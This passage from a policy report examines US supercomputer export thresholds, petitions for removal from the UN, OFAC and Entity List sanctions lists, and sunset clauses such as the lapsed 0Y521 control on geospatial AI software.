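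GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) suggested that Congress insist on full compliance with the Act before any further change. Congress did not act on the suggestion, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented, commenting that the executive branch had revised the limits several times "without adequate justification".

### Linking small computers together

The best argument for the increases was that buyers could get around the limits by clustering, which means splitting a problem into parts and running them on many ordinary computers joined by a network. The limits applied to single machines, so a buyer could legally import many small ones and link them. In May 1999 a technical committee that advised Commerce reported that clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000. A research centre in India had built a cluster, and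 GAO concluded in 2000 that the control system was ineffective.

Processors were even easier to buy than complete computers. Harold Johnson of GAO told a Senate committee in *Export Controls* (2000) that American companies could sell processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence.

Clusters were easier to build than to run. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that without a manufacturer's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data around, operators had to do everything by hand. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American makers, and warned against using them to justify lifting controls on every class of computer. Other Defense officials disagreed. The State Department argued in its reply to the 2002 audit that clusters could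 do the same work in the "vast majority of applications", and that the American nuclear laboratories were moving to them. Later evidence supported State's view. Commerce told GAO that by November 2005, 360 of the 500 fastest listed computers in the world were clusters.

Commerce also responded to GAO in 2002 by quoting its 2000 finding that the controls were ineffective. GAO answered that a cluster was still slower and harder to operate, and that a higher limit would spare foreign weapons designers the trouble of using one. Both points can be true, since a control that buyers can get around may still delay them.

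If buyers could link small machines into a large one, a limit on single machines failed at 28,000 MTOPS and would fail at 190,000 too. Clustering was therefore a reason to drop the control or move it to the parts that made clusters possible, not to raise the threshold every few months as the United States did. Controlling those parts is closer to how the United States now limits AI chips.

### A new formula

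Raising a limit lifts export controls on every machine between the old threshold and the new one, regardless of how useful the machine is for weapons work. A different formula for measuring performance can distinguish between machines with the same nominal speed.

MTOPS had needed replacing for years. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored both the time taken to fetch data from memory and the connections between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that it also counted the short calculations that cheap chips perform for sound and video, which could overstate their power for scientific work by a factor of two. It arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and matter more to national security.

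Officials had known of these faults since at least the late 1990s. They kept the measure partly because Congress had written it into the 1998 Act. When the European Union proposed dropping MTOPS from the Wassenaar controls in December 2001, the US government replied that it could not agree, in part because its own law required the measure.

The replacement, in April 2006, was Adjusted Peak Performance, which BIS measures in weighted teraflops:

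APP = w × R

R is the machine's peak speed in trillions of double-precision calculations per second, the kind that scientific work needs, and w is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. At a limit of 0.75 WT, a buyer in tier 3 could buy without a licence an ordinary machine with a peak of up to 2.5 trillion calculations a second, or a vector machine with a peak of up to 0.83 trillion. A single limit in MTOPS could not have treated the two types differently.

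A new formula need not loosen a control. For some of its lower limits, BIS found a chip that scored about the old limit in MTOPS, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. For tier 3, BIS set a new limit after considering what the government's own laboratories used, what the government could realistically control and what tier 3 countries could build. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for tier 3 since the 2002 increase, all but one fell below the new limit. The reform both targeted the control better and relaxed it substantially. Commerce expected licence applications to drop and then climb again as computers got faster.

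### Agreement abroad before the report at home

In 2002 the United States unilaterally raised its limit for tier 3 to 190,000 MTOPS, while the Wassenaar level stayed at 28,000. Commerce described this as a licence exception within the agreed level, but other Wassenaar members complained, and State Department officials feared that the increase would make consensus on other controls harder to reach.

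Since then the order has reversed. Wassenaar members agreed on 0.75 WT in December 2005, and the President's report reached Congress in February 2006. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2011), members agreed on the next increase, to 1.5 WT, in December 2009, the President reported in February 2011, and the limit changed that June, eighteen months after the agreement. BIS said the increase was meant to keep control of leading-edge computers while releasing older ones.

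Later increases took effect faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) took seven months to put the December 2011 agreement into effect. The Federal Register (2016) and the trade journal WorldECR (2017) record two more increases, each about nine months after a December meeting. The international step adds a check, because every member must consent. But by the time the government justifies a new threshold to Congress, it has already agreed on the number with some forty other governments, so it has little reason to reconsider.

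### Was the limit following the market or the danger?

Most of the increases ran ahead of the single machines on the market, although officials usually described them as catching up. Officials set the 12,300 MTOPS limit a year before the machine they expected was due, the 28,000 limit some months before, and the 190,000 limit at least a year before most makers planned to sell anything so fast. The 2,000 limit for military buyers lagged most clearly. It was still in force in October 1999, when a single Motorola chip scored 2,469. Every limit was below the performance of clusters until January 2001, when the 85,000 limit exceeded the 70,000 that clusters had reached by 1999.

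When computers improve quickly and the law imposes a wait, it makes sense to set a limit above the performance of today's machines, since one that matched them would be out of date when it took effect. But officials must then rely on forecasts, and the companies that want the increase have the best ones.

Nobody showed that the military risk had fallen. In its 1999 report to Congress, the administration acknowledged that it could not find a speed below which computers had no significant military use. It added that applications in the range it was freeing, such as aircraft design and submarine detection, would need controls if the machines were less widespread. Johnson noted that the 1995 Stanford study, which had supported the first relaxation, also recommended strict control over the spread of certain military applications that ran at 20,000 MTOPS or more, a level the limit passed in August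 2000. Defense officials told GAO that the 2002 limit reflected the market and what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own needs.

The Energy Department produced the closest thing to a risk assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the relaxation. It concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, and would help Russia's less because Russia already had so much test data.

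The administration replied, in effect, that this danger did not matter to the decision because the control could no longer keep computers from a weapons laboratory. This holds only if buyers could get equivalent machines anyway, and for single machines the evidence was thin. In 1998 GAO found that the only foreign competitors of any size were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. Japan sold no computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more to China, Russia or India in 2001. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Earlier relaxations had therefore produced some of the evidence for later ones.

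There is also little evidence of harm. GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had secretly upgraded American machines beyond the limits, and the agencies had no cases to report.

Officials did cite reduced risk when they moved countries between tiers. BIS moved Bulgaria from tier 3 to tier 1 in 2006 because its government had strengthened its export controls, and did the same for Albania and Croatia in 2011, after both tightened their controls and joined NATO.

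## Sanctions lists and the US Entity List: petitions for removal

The supercomputer limits covered every buyer in a group of countries, and no buyer could formally ask officials to reconsider its own case. Sanctions lists and the US Entity List instead restrict particular people or companies because of something a government believes about them. A listed person or company can file a delisting petition arguing that the belief was wrong or no longer holds.

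Removal procedures vary a great deal from list to list, as three examples show. The United Nations keeps a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group (ISIL). The US Treasury keeps several lists, the best known being the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. The US Commerce Department's Entity List matters most for AI because it includes Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, and AI developers such as SenseTime and Zhipu.

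| | UN ISIL and Al-Qaida list | Treasury's SDN List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a listing | Frozen assets, travel ban, arms embargo | Frozen assets, and Americans may not deal with the party | Suppliers need a US licence |
| Who examines a petition | An independent Ombudsperson | The office that made the list | The committee that made the list |
| Time limits | Set for each stage | None | A vote within 30 days of a proposal, unless all members agree to wait |
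| What removal takes | A recommendation that the committee does not unanimously reject | A decision by the office | A unanimous vote |
| If nobody acts | After a recommendation to delist, the name comes off | The name stays | The name stays |

### The UN Ombudsperson

A committee of the Security Council's fifteen members runs the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, because he had never had a proper chance to answer the evidence. If European courts kept striking down such freezes, Europe could not enforce the Council's sanctions. In December 2009 the Council created the office of the Ombudsperson, who examines petitions for removal and reports to the committee. Kadi petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from the list in 2012.

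After receiving a petition, the Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments, mainly those that proposed the name and those of the countries where the petitioner lives or holds citizenship. The Ombudsperson can extend this stage by up to two months, or shorten it if the governments that proposed the name do not oppose removal. Two months of dialogue follow, extendable by two more, in which the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner and usually interviews them in person. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

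The Ombudsperson asks whether, at the time of the review, there is enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Someone who raised money for Al-Qaida in 2001 can therefore be removed from the list by showing that they have since cut ties with the group.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all the members agree to keep it. Without that agreement, a member may have the question sent to the full Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide. The time limits add up to about eight months for a successful petition with no extensions and twelve with both, plus the time the committee needs to read the report. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of May 2024.

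The Ombudsperson's office accepted 111 petitions in its first fourteen years, according to *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). The committee decided 102 of them after the full procedure, granting 71 and refusing 31. Granting those 71 petitions took 66 people and 28 organisations off the sanctions list. The committee removed another four people before the Ombudsperson had finished their cases, one petitioner withdrew, and four cases were still open.

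The 70 per cent success rate can't be applied to the whole list, because people with weak cases have less reason to petition. Few people petition. Richard Malanjum, who then held the post, had received no new petitions in the previous six months and thought one reason might be that people on the list did not know the office existed. Companies have hardly used it, and individuals acting alone brought 102 of the 111 cases.

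The committee removed another name in June 2025 after an Ombudsperson petition, according to a UN press release reproduced in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*. It removed three more on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). Those three removals did not necessarily result from petitions, because governments can also ask the committee to remove a name.

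The procedure depends on governments sharing what they know. In the two cases that Malanjum closed in the half-year to September 2024, seven governments never replied to requests for information. Others sent only their opinion on whether the person should stay on the list. The office had 22 arrangements with governments for seeing classified material, but Malanjum wanted more signed in advance because the time limits leave little time to negotiate one during a case. When governments send nothing, the Ombudsperson has less material to support the listing, so in practice governments bear much of the burden of proof.

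The office's mandate is temporary. The Council last extended it in June 2024, until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. If the Council did not renew it, the list would remain but lose its only independent reviewer.

### The US Treasury

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides who goes on its sanctions lists and reviews petitions for removal. Under section 501.807 of the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR), a petitioner may argue that there was not enough basis for the sanction or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. The petitioner may also propose remedies, such as reorganising a company or having a director resign. OFAC can refuse a meeting, but it must send a written decision once it has finished its review.

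OFAC's *Reconsideration Request Form* explains both arguments in more detail. To show an insufficient basis, a petitioner has to point to facts that already existed when the sanction began, for example that OFAC confused them with someone else or that they had already left the job that got them listed. To show changed circumstances, they might prove that they have since resigned, closed the company or stopped the harmful activity, but a promise to do so is not enough.

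The form's examples of changed circumstances all concern the petitioner. Its definition also includes circumstances that "otherwise changed", so a company could try arguing that the technology it supplies has become harmless or that everyone now sells it. But OFAC designed the procedure around conduct and describes the ultimate goal of sanctions as changing behaviour, so a petition is a poor way to show that society has adapted to a danger.

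On 29 June 2026, OFAC opened an online portal for petitions, which OFAC (2026) described as a way to collect the necessary information at the start instead of through rounds of questions. Petitioners can also use it to request a "courtesy document", a redacted list of the unclassified sources behind their listing. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Launches Online Reconsideration Portal for Seeking Removal from Sanctions Lists* (2026) notes that the legal standard and the petitioner's burden of proof have not changed.

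Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* describes the steps after filing. OFAC aims to check within seven to ten business days that a petition is complete. It then reinvestigates the whole case, typically sending a first questionnaire within 90 days, and consults other agencies if it needs to. Petitioners who miss a deadline for answering may lose their case. OFAC has no deadline for its decision, as Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) confirms. After a refusal, petitioners can apply again, but they need new arguments or evidence to expect a different answer.

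Petitioning also carries a risk. The form asks individuals for five years of addresses, jobs and sources of income, and for their bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and any dealings with other people on OFAC's lists. OFAC's *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, a filing with the White House budget office, states that the agency may use the reports it collects under these rules for new sanctions and enforcement. An innocent petitioner may have little to fear, but someone who has left a criminal network may be reluctant to name its other members.

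In the same filing, OFAC estimated that the portal would receive about 300 submissions a year. A member of the public had asked the agency to add statistics on outcomes and workload, but OFAC replied that it couldn't take up every suggestion, citing technology and budget. Without such figures, nobody outside the agency can calculate a success rate for petitions to compare with the Ombudsperson's 70 per cent.

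OFAC announces some of the removals it makes on its own initiative. Willkie's *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions list as part of modernization initiative* (2026) dates the largest recent batch to 27 July 2026. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, those removed included dead people, defunct companies and targets listed more than twenty years earlier. Some entries held too little information for a bank to recognise the person. OFAC also found 18 sets of duplicates. A list that changes only in response to petitions will accumulate entries like these, partly because the heirs of dead people may not know how to file one.

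### Bargaining over the terms

Some petitions lead to negotiations, in which OFAC may agree to remove a company if it accepts written conditions. The commentary *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.807* lists such agreements with the German trade-finance firm Deutsche Forfait, the payments company PacNet, and the Russian metals and energy group EN+.

In April 2018 OFAC sanctioned the oligarch Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including EN+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. Aluminium prices jumped, and factories in Europe warned that they might run out of supplies. That December OFAC announced that it would delist the companies because Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in EN+ from about 70 per cent to below 45 per cent and to give up control of the board. The companies also accepted audits and had to report regularly to OFAC. In January 2019, 57 senators voted to advance a resolution blocking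 the removal, three short of the 60 they needed, and the companies came off the list later that month.

OFAC sanctioned the companies because Deripaska controlled them, and his control did shrink. But OFAC had also been extending the deadline for customers to stop trading with Rusal, and it would have had a strong reason to settle even on weaker terms. The audits at least gave OFAC a way to find out if Deripaska took control again.

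Some companies can be released from sanctions without a petition. OFAC freezes the assets of any firm that sanctioned parties own by 50 per cent or more, even if the firm itself is not listed. If those owners reduce their stake below 50 per cent through a sale wholly outside the United States, the freeze ends automatically, according to the commentary on section 501.807. Automatic release works because ownership is fairly clear, although OFAC watches for sham sales and may punish them.

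### What courts will review, and Tornado Cash

A party that OFAC refuses to delist can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Judges mostly defer to OFAC on the facts, and the government can show them classified evidence that the plaintiff never sees. A plaintiff who wins gets only the delisting, because the Act doesn't allow damages, as Chambers notes. Courts are less deferential about what the law allows OFAC to sanction, which is how a piece of software came off the list in 2025.

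Tornado Cash is a "mixer" on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions maintained by thousands of computers. Users pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes it hard for observers to link the deposit to the withdrawal. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on Ethereum, run the pools without a human operator. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to alter or delete the contracts that hold the pools.

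OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The Treasury said that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean government hacking group. The sanctions listing included the addresses of its smart contracts, so it also barred Americans from using Tornado Cash for otherwise lawful reasons, such as hiding their savings from thieves.

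The petition procedure was not much help to the users, because section 501.807 allows petitions only from a sanctioned person or the majority owner of sanctioned property. Six users, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in a Texas federal court in August 2023 and won on appeal on 26 November 2024.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets a president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes being able to keep others away from it. Nobody, including the people who wrote the contracts, can stop a North Korean hacker or anyone else from using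 them, and they kept running after the sanctions began. The court accepted that the government's concerns about money laundering were legitimate, but said they were for Congress to address.

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, two years and seven months after listing it. The Treasury said it had used its discretion after reviewing the legal and policy questions, and that it was still deeply concerned about North Korean hacking. It then argued that the removal made the lawsuit against the sanctions moot. The Texas judge disagreed because OFAC could list Tornado Cash again, and in April 2025 barred OFAC from enforcing the sanctions.

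Tornado Cash came off the sanctions list without any finding that it had become less dangerous, and the court never had to decide how dangerous it was. The ruling covers only smart contracts that nobody can change. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list.

Sanctioning an AI model that anyone can download would raise some of the same difficulties. Its developer can't stop people from running copies they already have, and most of those people would have no right to petition. But a developer usually owns the copyright in the model and sets its licence terms, so a court could more easily find property there than in Tornado Cash. OFAC could also list the developer, as the Commerce Department has done with several Chinese AI companies.

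### The Entity List: easier to join than to leave

BIS (2008) gave companies an explicit right to request removal from the Entity List, in the same rule that widened the reasons for adding them. The company writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee, explaining why its entry should be removed or changed. An official replies in writing, and that reply is final, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for requesting removal or modification*. Unlike OFAC's form, the procedure doesn't limit a company to particular arguments, so the company could cite changes in the outside world as well as in its own conduct. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours, which may be about right for writing the letter but not for the investigation needed to make it convincing.

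The committee has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by Treasury where appropriate. As of August 2026, BIS's regulation still required a majority vote to add an entry and a unanimous vote to remove or modify one. Whether four or five departments take part, three votes are enough to add a company, and any one member can then block its removal. To vote to add a company, members need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests.

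The voting rule is a little less rigid than it sounds, because a department that loses a vote can take the matter to a more senior committee, then to cabinet level and finally to the President. According to BIS, the first committee also reviews the entire list every year, so a company can be removed without petitioning. The annual review follows the same voting rule, though, and doesn't help a company that no department wants to defend.

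Courts offer less help with the Entity List than with the Treasury's lists. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2022 a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong shirt manufacturer that Commerce had listed over forced labour in Xinjiang, asked a federal appeals court to suspend its listing. Because of the exemption, the subsidiary had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its legal powers, and the judges found that Commerce probably hadn't.

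The Entity List does less damage to a company than the SDN List, which may partly excuse its weaker safeguards. A listed company's assets are not frozen, and it can still trade with Americans in anything outside US export controls. Suppliers can apply for a licence for the rest. But if BIS intends to refuse licences for Nvidia's best chips, the licence requirement is close to a ban for an AI developer that needs them.

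### Removals and suspensions, 2023 to 2026

Some removals in these years followed a change in a company's behaviour or new evidence about the company, while others followed talks between governments. The table includes one change to the Unverified List, a lesser BIS list of firms that American officials have been unable to check.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 33 firms, 27 of them Chinese, leave the Unverified List | China lets US officials carry out inspections |
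| November 2023 | A Chinese police forensics institute leaves the Entity List | China agrees to act against fentanyl ingredients |
| October 2024 | Sandvine, a network-equipment maker, leaves | It withdraws from dozens of countries |
| January 2025 | Three Indian nuclear organisations leave | The US and India agree on closer energy cooperation |
| Autumn 2025 | BIS lets Arrow Electronics resume normal business | Arrow responds to the listing of its Asian subsidiaries |
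| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | A trade deal between Presidents Trump and Xi |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | Further US–China trade talks |

Sandvine is the clearest case of a company being removed from the list after changing its conduct. BIS listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its equipment to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine replaced its leadership, left 32 countries that it judged undemocratic and began leaving 24 more. It also promised 1 per cent of its profits to groups defending internet freedom. BIS removed it from the list that October. The reasons for the removal closely match those for the listing, and outsiders could check most of them.

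The Arrow case moved faster. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese and Hong Kong subsidiaries of Arrow, an American distributor of electronic parts, over components found in the drones of Iranian-backed armed groups. Within about ten days BIS had allowed Arrow to resume normal business, according to the subtitle of Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025). That is too little time to rebuild a compliance department, so BIS probably accepted new information or assurances. Arrow's American head office could also reach officials directly. A small firm in Shenzhen with equally good evidence would likely have waited longer.

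BIS removed the forensics institute from the Entity List in November 2023 without claiming that it had changed. Commerce had listed the institute, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, in 2020 for its part in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. China complained that the listing hindered cooperation on drugs. The removal came the day after President Biden met President Xi in California and the two announced that China would act against companies making ingredients for fentanyl. Fentanyl was killing about 70,000 Americans a year, so the exchange may well have been worth it, but it had nothing to do with the abuses in Xinjiang.

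The other two removals are harder to classify. The 27 Chinese firms left the Unverified List because officials had finally been able to check them, which is what removal requires. But the checks were possible only because China had begun to allow them, and BIS announced the removals a week before the US Commerce Secretary flew to Beijing. The Indian organisations had been on the Entity List since the late 1990s, around the time of India's nuclear tests. Since then, the US had signed a civil nuclear agreement with India and come to treat it as a partner. The risk, as Washington saw it, had probably fallen years before it removed the organisations.

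#### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule was the largest change to the Entity List in these years, but the US suspended it after six weeks. Before the rule, a listed company could place orders through a subsidiary with a different name. From 29 September 2025 the restrictions applied automatically to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, much as they do under OFAC's 50 per cent rule. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals in many magnets and motors, and President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. He and President Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The US suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls.

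BIS filed its two-month extension four days before the year ran out. It made no finding about whether listed companies still buy through their subsidiaries, the practice that prompted the rule. BIS relied on an exemption from the usual public consultation, and it had not considered the comments on the original rule, but is keeping them for later rulemaking.

China matched the extension to the day. In April 2025 it had put 16 US organisations on its export control list, which banned exports to them of items with both civilian and military uses, but it later suspended the ban. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that the suspension would continue for two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported the same for 11 American firms on a separate list that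 bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. Both suspensions replace a ban with a requirement that Chinese companies apply for permission before dealing with the listed organisations.

The Chinese ministry said it acted to carry out what the two countries had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. Those talks took place in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The BIS notice doesn't mention the talks, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce, and the matching dates leave little doubt about the link.

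A two-month suspension maintains the threat of restrictions during the talks. It also prevents suppliers from planning, since a chip distributor can't tell in November whether a customer's subsidiary will need a licence in mid-January.

### Should leaving a list be hard?

Officials who want a high bar for removal usually argue first that most of the evidence is in the company's own files. A company can appear to have changed by replacing a director or moving a contract to a cousin's firm, so it is reasonable to make it prove its case and to punish it for false answers. A mistaken removal is also hard to undo, since a company can buy years' worth of chips during three months off the list.

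One justification for requiring unanimity is that the departments have different information and priorities. Commerce looks after exporters, while Defense may have intelligence about where a chip ended up that it is unwilling to describe even to the rest of the committee. A veto lets Defense protect the country without revealing a source. The difficulty of removal may also give companies a stronger incentive to change. Sandvine might not have left 56 countries if a written request had been enough to get it off the list.

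The due-process reply is that BIS and OFAC can list a company without a hearing and on evidence it may never see. This is easier to defend as an emergency measure, when a warning would give the company time to move its money or stockpile parts, than as a permanent one. Once the emergency has passed, the company has to disprove a case it can see only in part, before the same officials who brought it. Kadi won in Europe on roughly this argument. The argument is stronger against OFAC, which freezes everything a person owns, than against the Entity List.

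Supporters of due process can also point to the Ombudsperson. For more than a decade, the Al-Qaida sanctions committee has had to remove a name when the Ombudsperson recommends it, unless every member objects. By May 2024 the committee had never overruled a recommendation. If diplomats from fifteen countries, several of them hostile to one another, can accept this rule for suspected terrorists, five departments of one government could accept a similar rule for a maker of surveillance cameras.

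The comparison is limited because most of the Ombudsperson's petitioners are individuals, and an interview can reveal a lot about whether one person has left a movement. An interview with the head of an AI company would reveal much less about who uses its models. When BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, it said the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. To settle the dispute, a reviewer would need Zhipu's contracts and American intelligence on how the Chinese army uses its software. The Ombudsperson's 22 arrangements for classified information suggest that a reviewer could get the intelligence, at least when governments choose to cooperate. Access to the contracts would depend on China, which has little reason to let a foreign official read those of a military supplier.

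Parts of the Ombudsperson's procedure would transfer more easily. The committee could give each petitioner, including Chinese AI companies, a decision within a year, and it could publish how many requests it receives and grants. Companies will have a similar option in Europe, where the developer of an AI model that the EU has classed as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment. The committee could still refuse petitions under a deadline, but someone would have to defend each refusal.

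The record from 2023 to 2026 also weakens the argument that the unanimity rule keeps dangerous companies on the list. The departments on the committee all answer to the President, so their vote is unlikely to stop a removal that the White House wants as part of a deal. The police institute came off the list with no public evidence that its work in Xinjiang had changed. The rule is a much greater obstacle to a company that can offer only proof that it has changed, since any one department can reject that proof.

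## Export controls and sanctions with an expiry date

A company stays on the Entity List if nobody acts, but a restriction with a sunset clause ends unless it is renewed. The effect of a sunset clause depends on how hard renewal is. The agency that wrote one US control on AI software only had to publish a notice to extend it. Extending the law behind most US export controls required a vote of Congress, and extending the European Union's sanctions on Russia requires the agreement of every member government.

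### A one-year control on AI software

The Commerce Control List sets out which American goods, software and technology need an export licence, and for which countries. Ordinary entries have no end date. In April 2012 BIS added a temporary category, 0Y521, for new items it wanted to control before a permanent entry was ready. Sellers need a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed a firm limit of three years, consisting of one year and two possible one-year extensions. Some commenters thought this was too long, but BIS replied in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) that three years might occasionally be too short. The final rule therefore lets the Under Secretary who heads BIS extend a control beyond the third year by finding that this serves national security or foreign policy. BIS can extend a control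 into a second or third year only if the US government has already proposed the control to the relevant international group. BIS must publish every extension, and companies cannot use the ordinary appeals process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the category to AI on 6 January 2020. The control covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI system suited to recognising images, to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. Under *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program needed a licence only if it did four things. It had to let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface. It also had to standardise the examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and then find the same object in new images. A program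 without a graphical interface was therefore outside the control.

Using the category's standard wording, BIS said that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justified the control. It did not say which reason applied or name a use or country that worried it, so there was no stated danger to check when the control was due to expire.

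| Date | What happened | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | Control begins, for one year | Possible military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy |
| 6 January 2021 | First extension | The Wassenaar Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic |
| 6 January 2022 | Second extension | Limited talks in 2021 had left too little time for the US proposal |
| January 2023 | Control lapses | Wassenaar members did not reach consensus |

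The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2021) made the first extension on the last day it could, and did the same with the second (BIS, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). Its reasons for both extensions concerned the diplomatic timetable, and it did not have to show that the software was still as sensitive as in 2020. BIS held no public consultation on the 2022 extension, saying that it was "merely technical" and changed nobody's obligations. Without that extension, though, the worldwide licence requirement would have ended.

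The Under Secretary could have extended the control again in January 2023 but did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page records only the failed proposal and the expiry. It lists 46 other controls adopted under the same section of the 2018 export law, all agreed in international groups. Russia, a member of Wassenaar, invaded Ukraine in February 2022, during the last year of talks, so the proposal may have failed for reasons unrelated to the software.

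The failure to agree was a fair reason to let the control expire, since foreign companies could still have sold similar software, but it did not show whether the software had become less dangerous. In an earlier case, temporary controls became permanent. BIS had put software and technology for folding aircraft wings in the temporary category, Wassenaar agreed to control them in 2014, and they moved to permanent entries in May 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015). In both cases the outcome followed the international decision.

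After the lapse, the software became "EAR99", the label for items that export law covers but the Control List does not name. Suppliers still need a licence to send such items to a company on the Entity List.

Sellers could also easily have missed the change, because a lapse needs no announcement. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still contained the entry, with its end date of January 2023 in a side column. The entry above it, for an epoxy that hides components from X-ray inspection, had an end date of November 2016. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated notice to staff at a US government laboratory, describes the licence requirement but mentions no end date, so a researcher who relied on it might still be applying for licences.

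### A law that expired while its controls continued

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and BIS can control exports only because Congress has delegated some of that power to the President. Until 2018, Congress delegated this power for a few years at a time. The first comprehensive peacetime law, the Export Control Act of 1949, was due to lapse in 1951. Congress had renewed it seven times by 1965, largely without amendment. *The Export Administration Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, attributes this to how little the perceived threat had changed.

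By 1969 relations with the Soviet Union were improving, and American companies were complaining that European and Japanese rivals faced looser rules. Congress replaced the law with a milder one. The government could still restrict goods that foreigners also sold, but it had to report its reasons to Congress and tell exporters why it refused a licence. The expiry date had brought the old law back to Congress every few years, and Congress relaxed it once circumstances had changed, which is roughly what supporters of sunset clauses hope for.

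From the 1970s Congress often missed the date. The law lapsed in 1976, and its 1979 successor, the Export Administration Act, lapsed in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001. Each time the President kept the controls in force in the same way:

1. The President declared a national emergency. Gerald Ford relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and later presidents on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate trade in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.
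2. An executive order continued the existing export regulations under the emergency law.
3. The President renewed the emergency every year by publishing a notice.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush named the expiry of the export law itself as the threat. The yearly notice was also a kind of sunset, but it needed only the President's signature, while renewing the Act also needed a majority in both houses of Congress. Congress could stop the process only by passing a resolution, which the President could veto.

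Emergency powers supported the system from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001 when Congress revived the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). BIS also changed the rules while the Act was expired, reorganising the whole body of regulations in 1996 and creating the 0Y521 category in 2012.

Enforcement did suffer when the Act expired. BIS's agents lost their police powers and had to be sworn in as special deputy US marshals. The emergency law did not explicitly protect the confidentiality of licence applications and, unlike the Act, did not let the President shield decisions from the courts. Its maximum criminal fine was $50,000 until 2007, when Congress raised it to $1 million. Meanwhile, American diplomats were urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export laws, although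 the US Act had expired.

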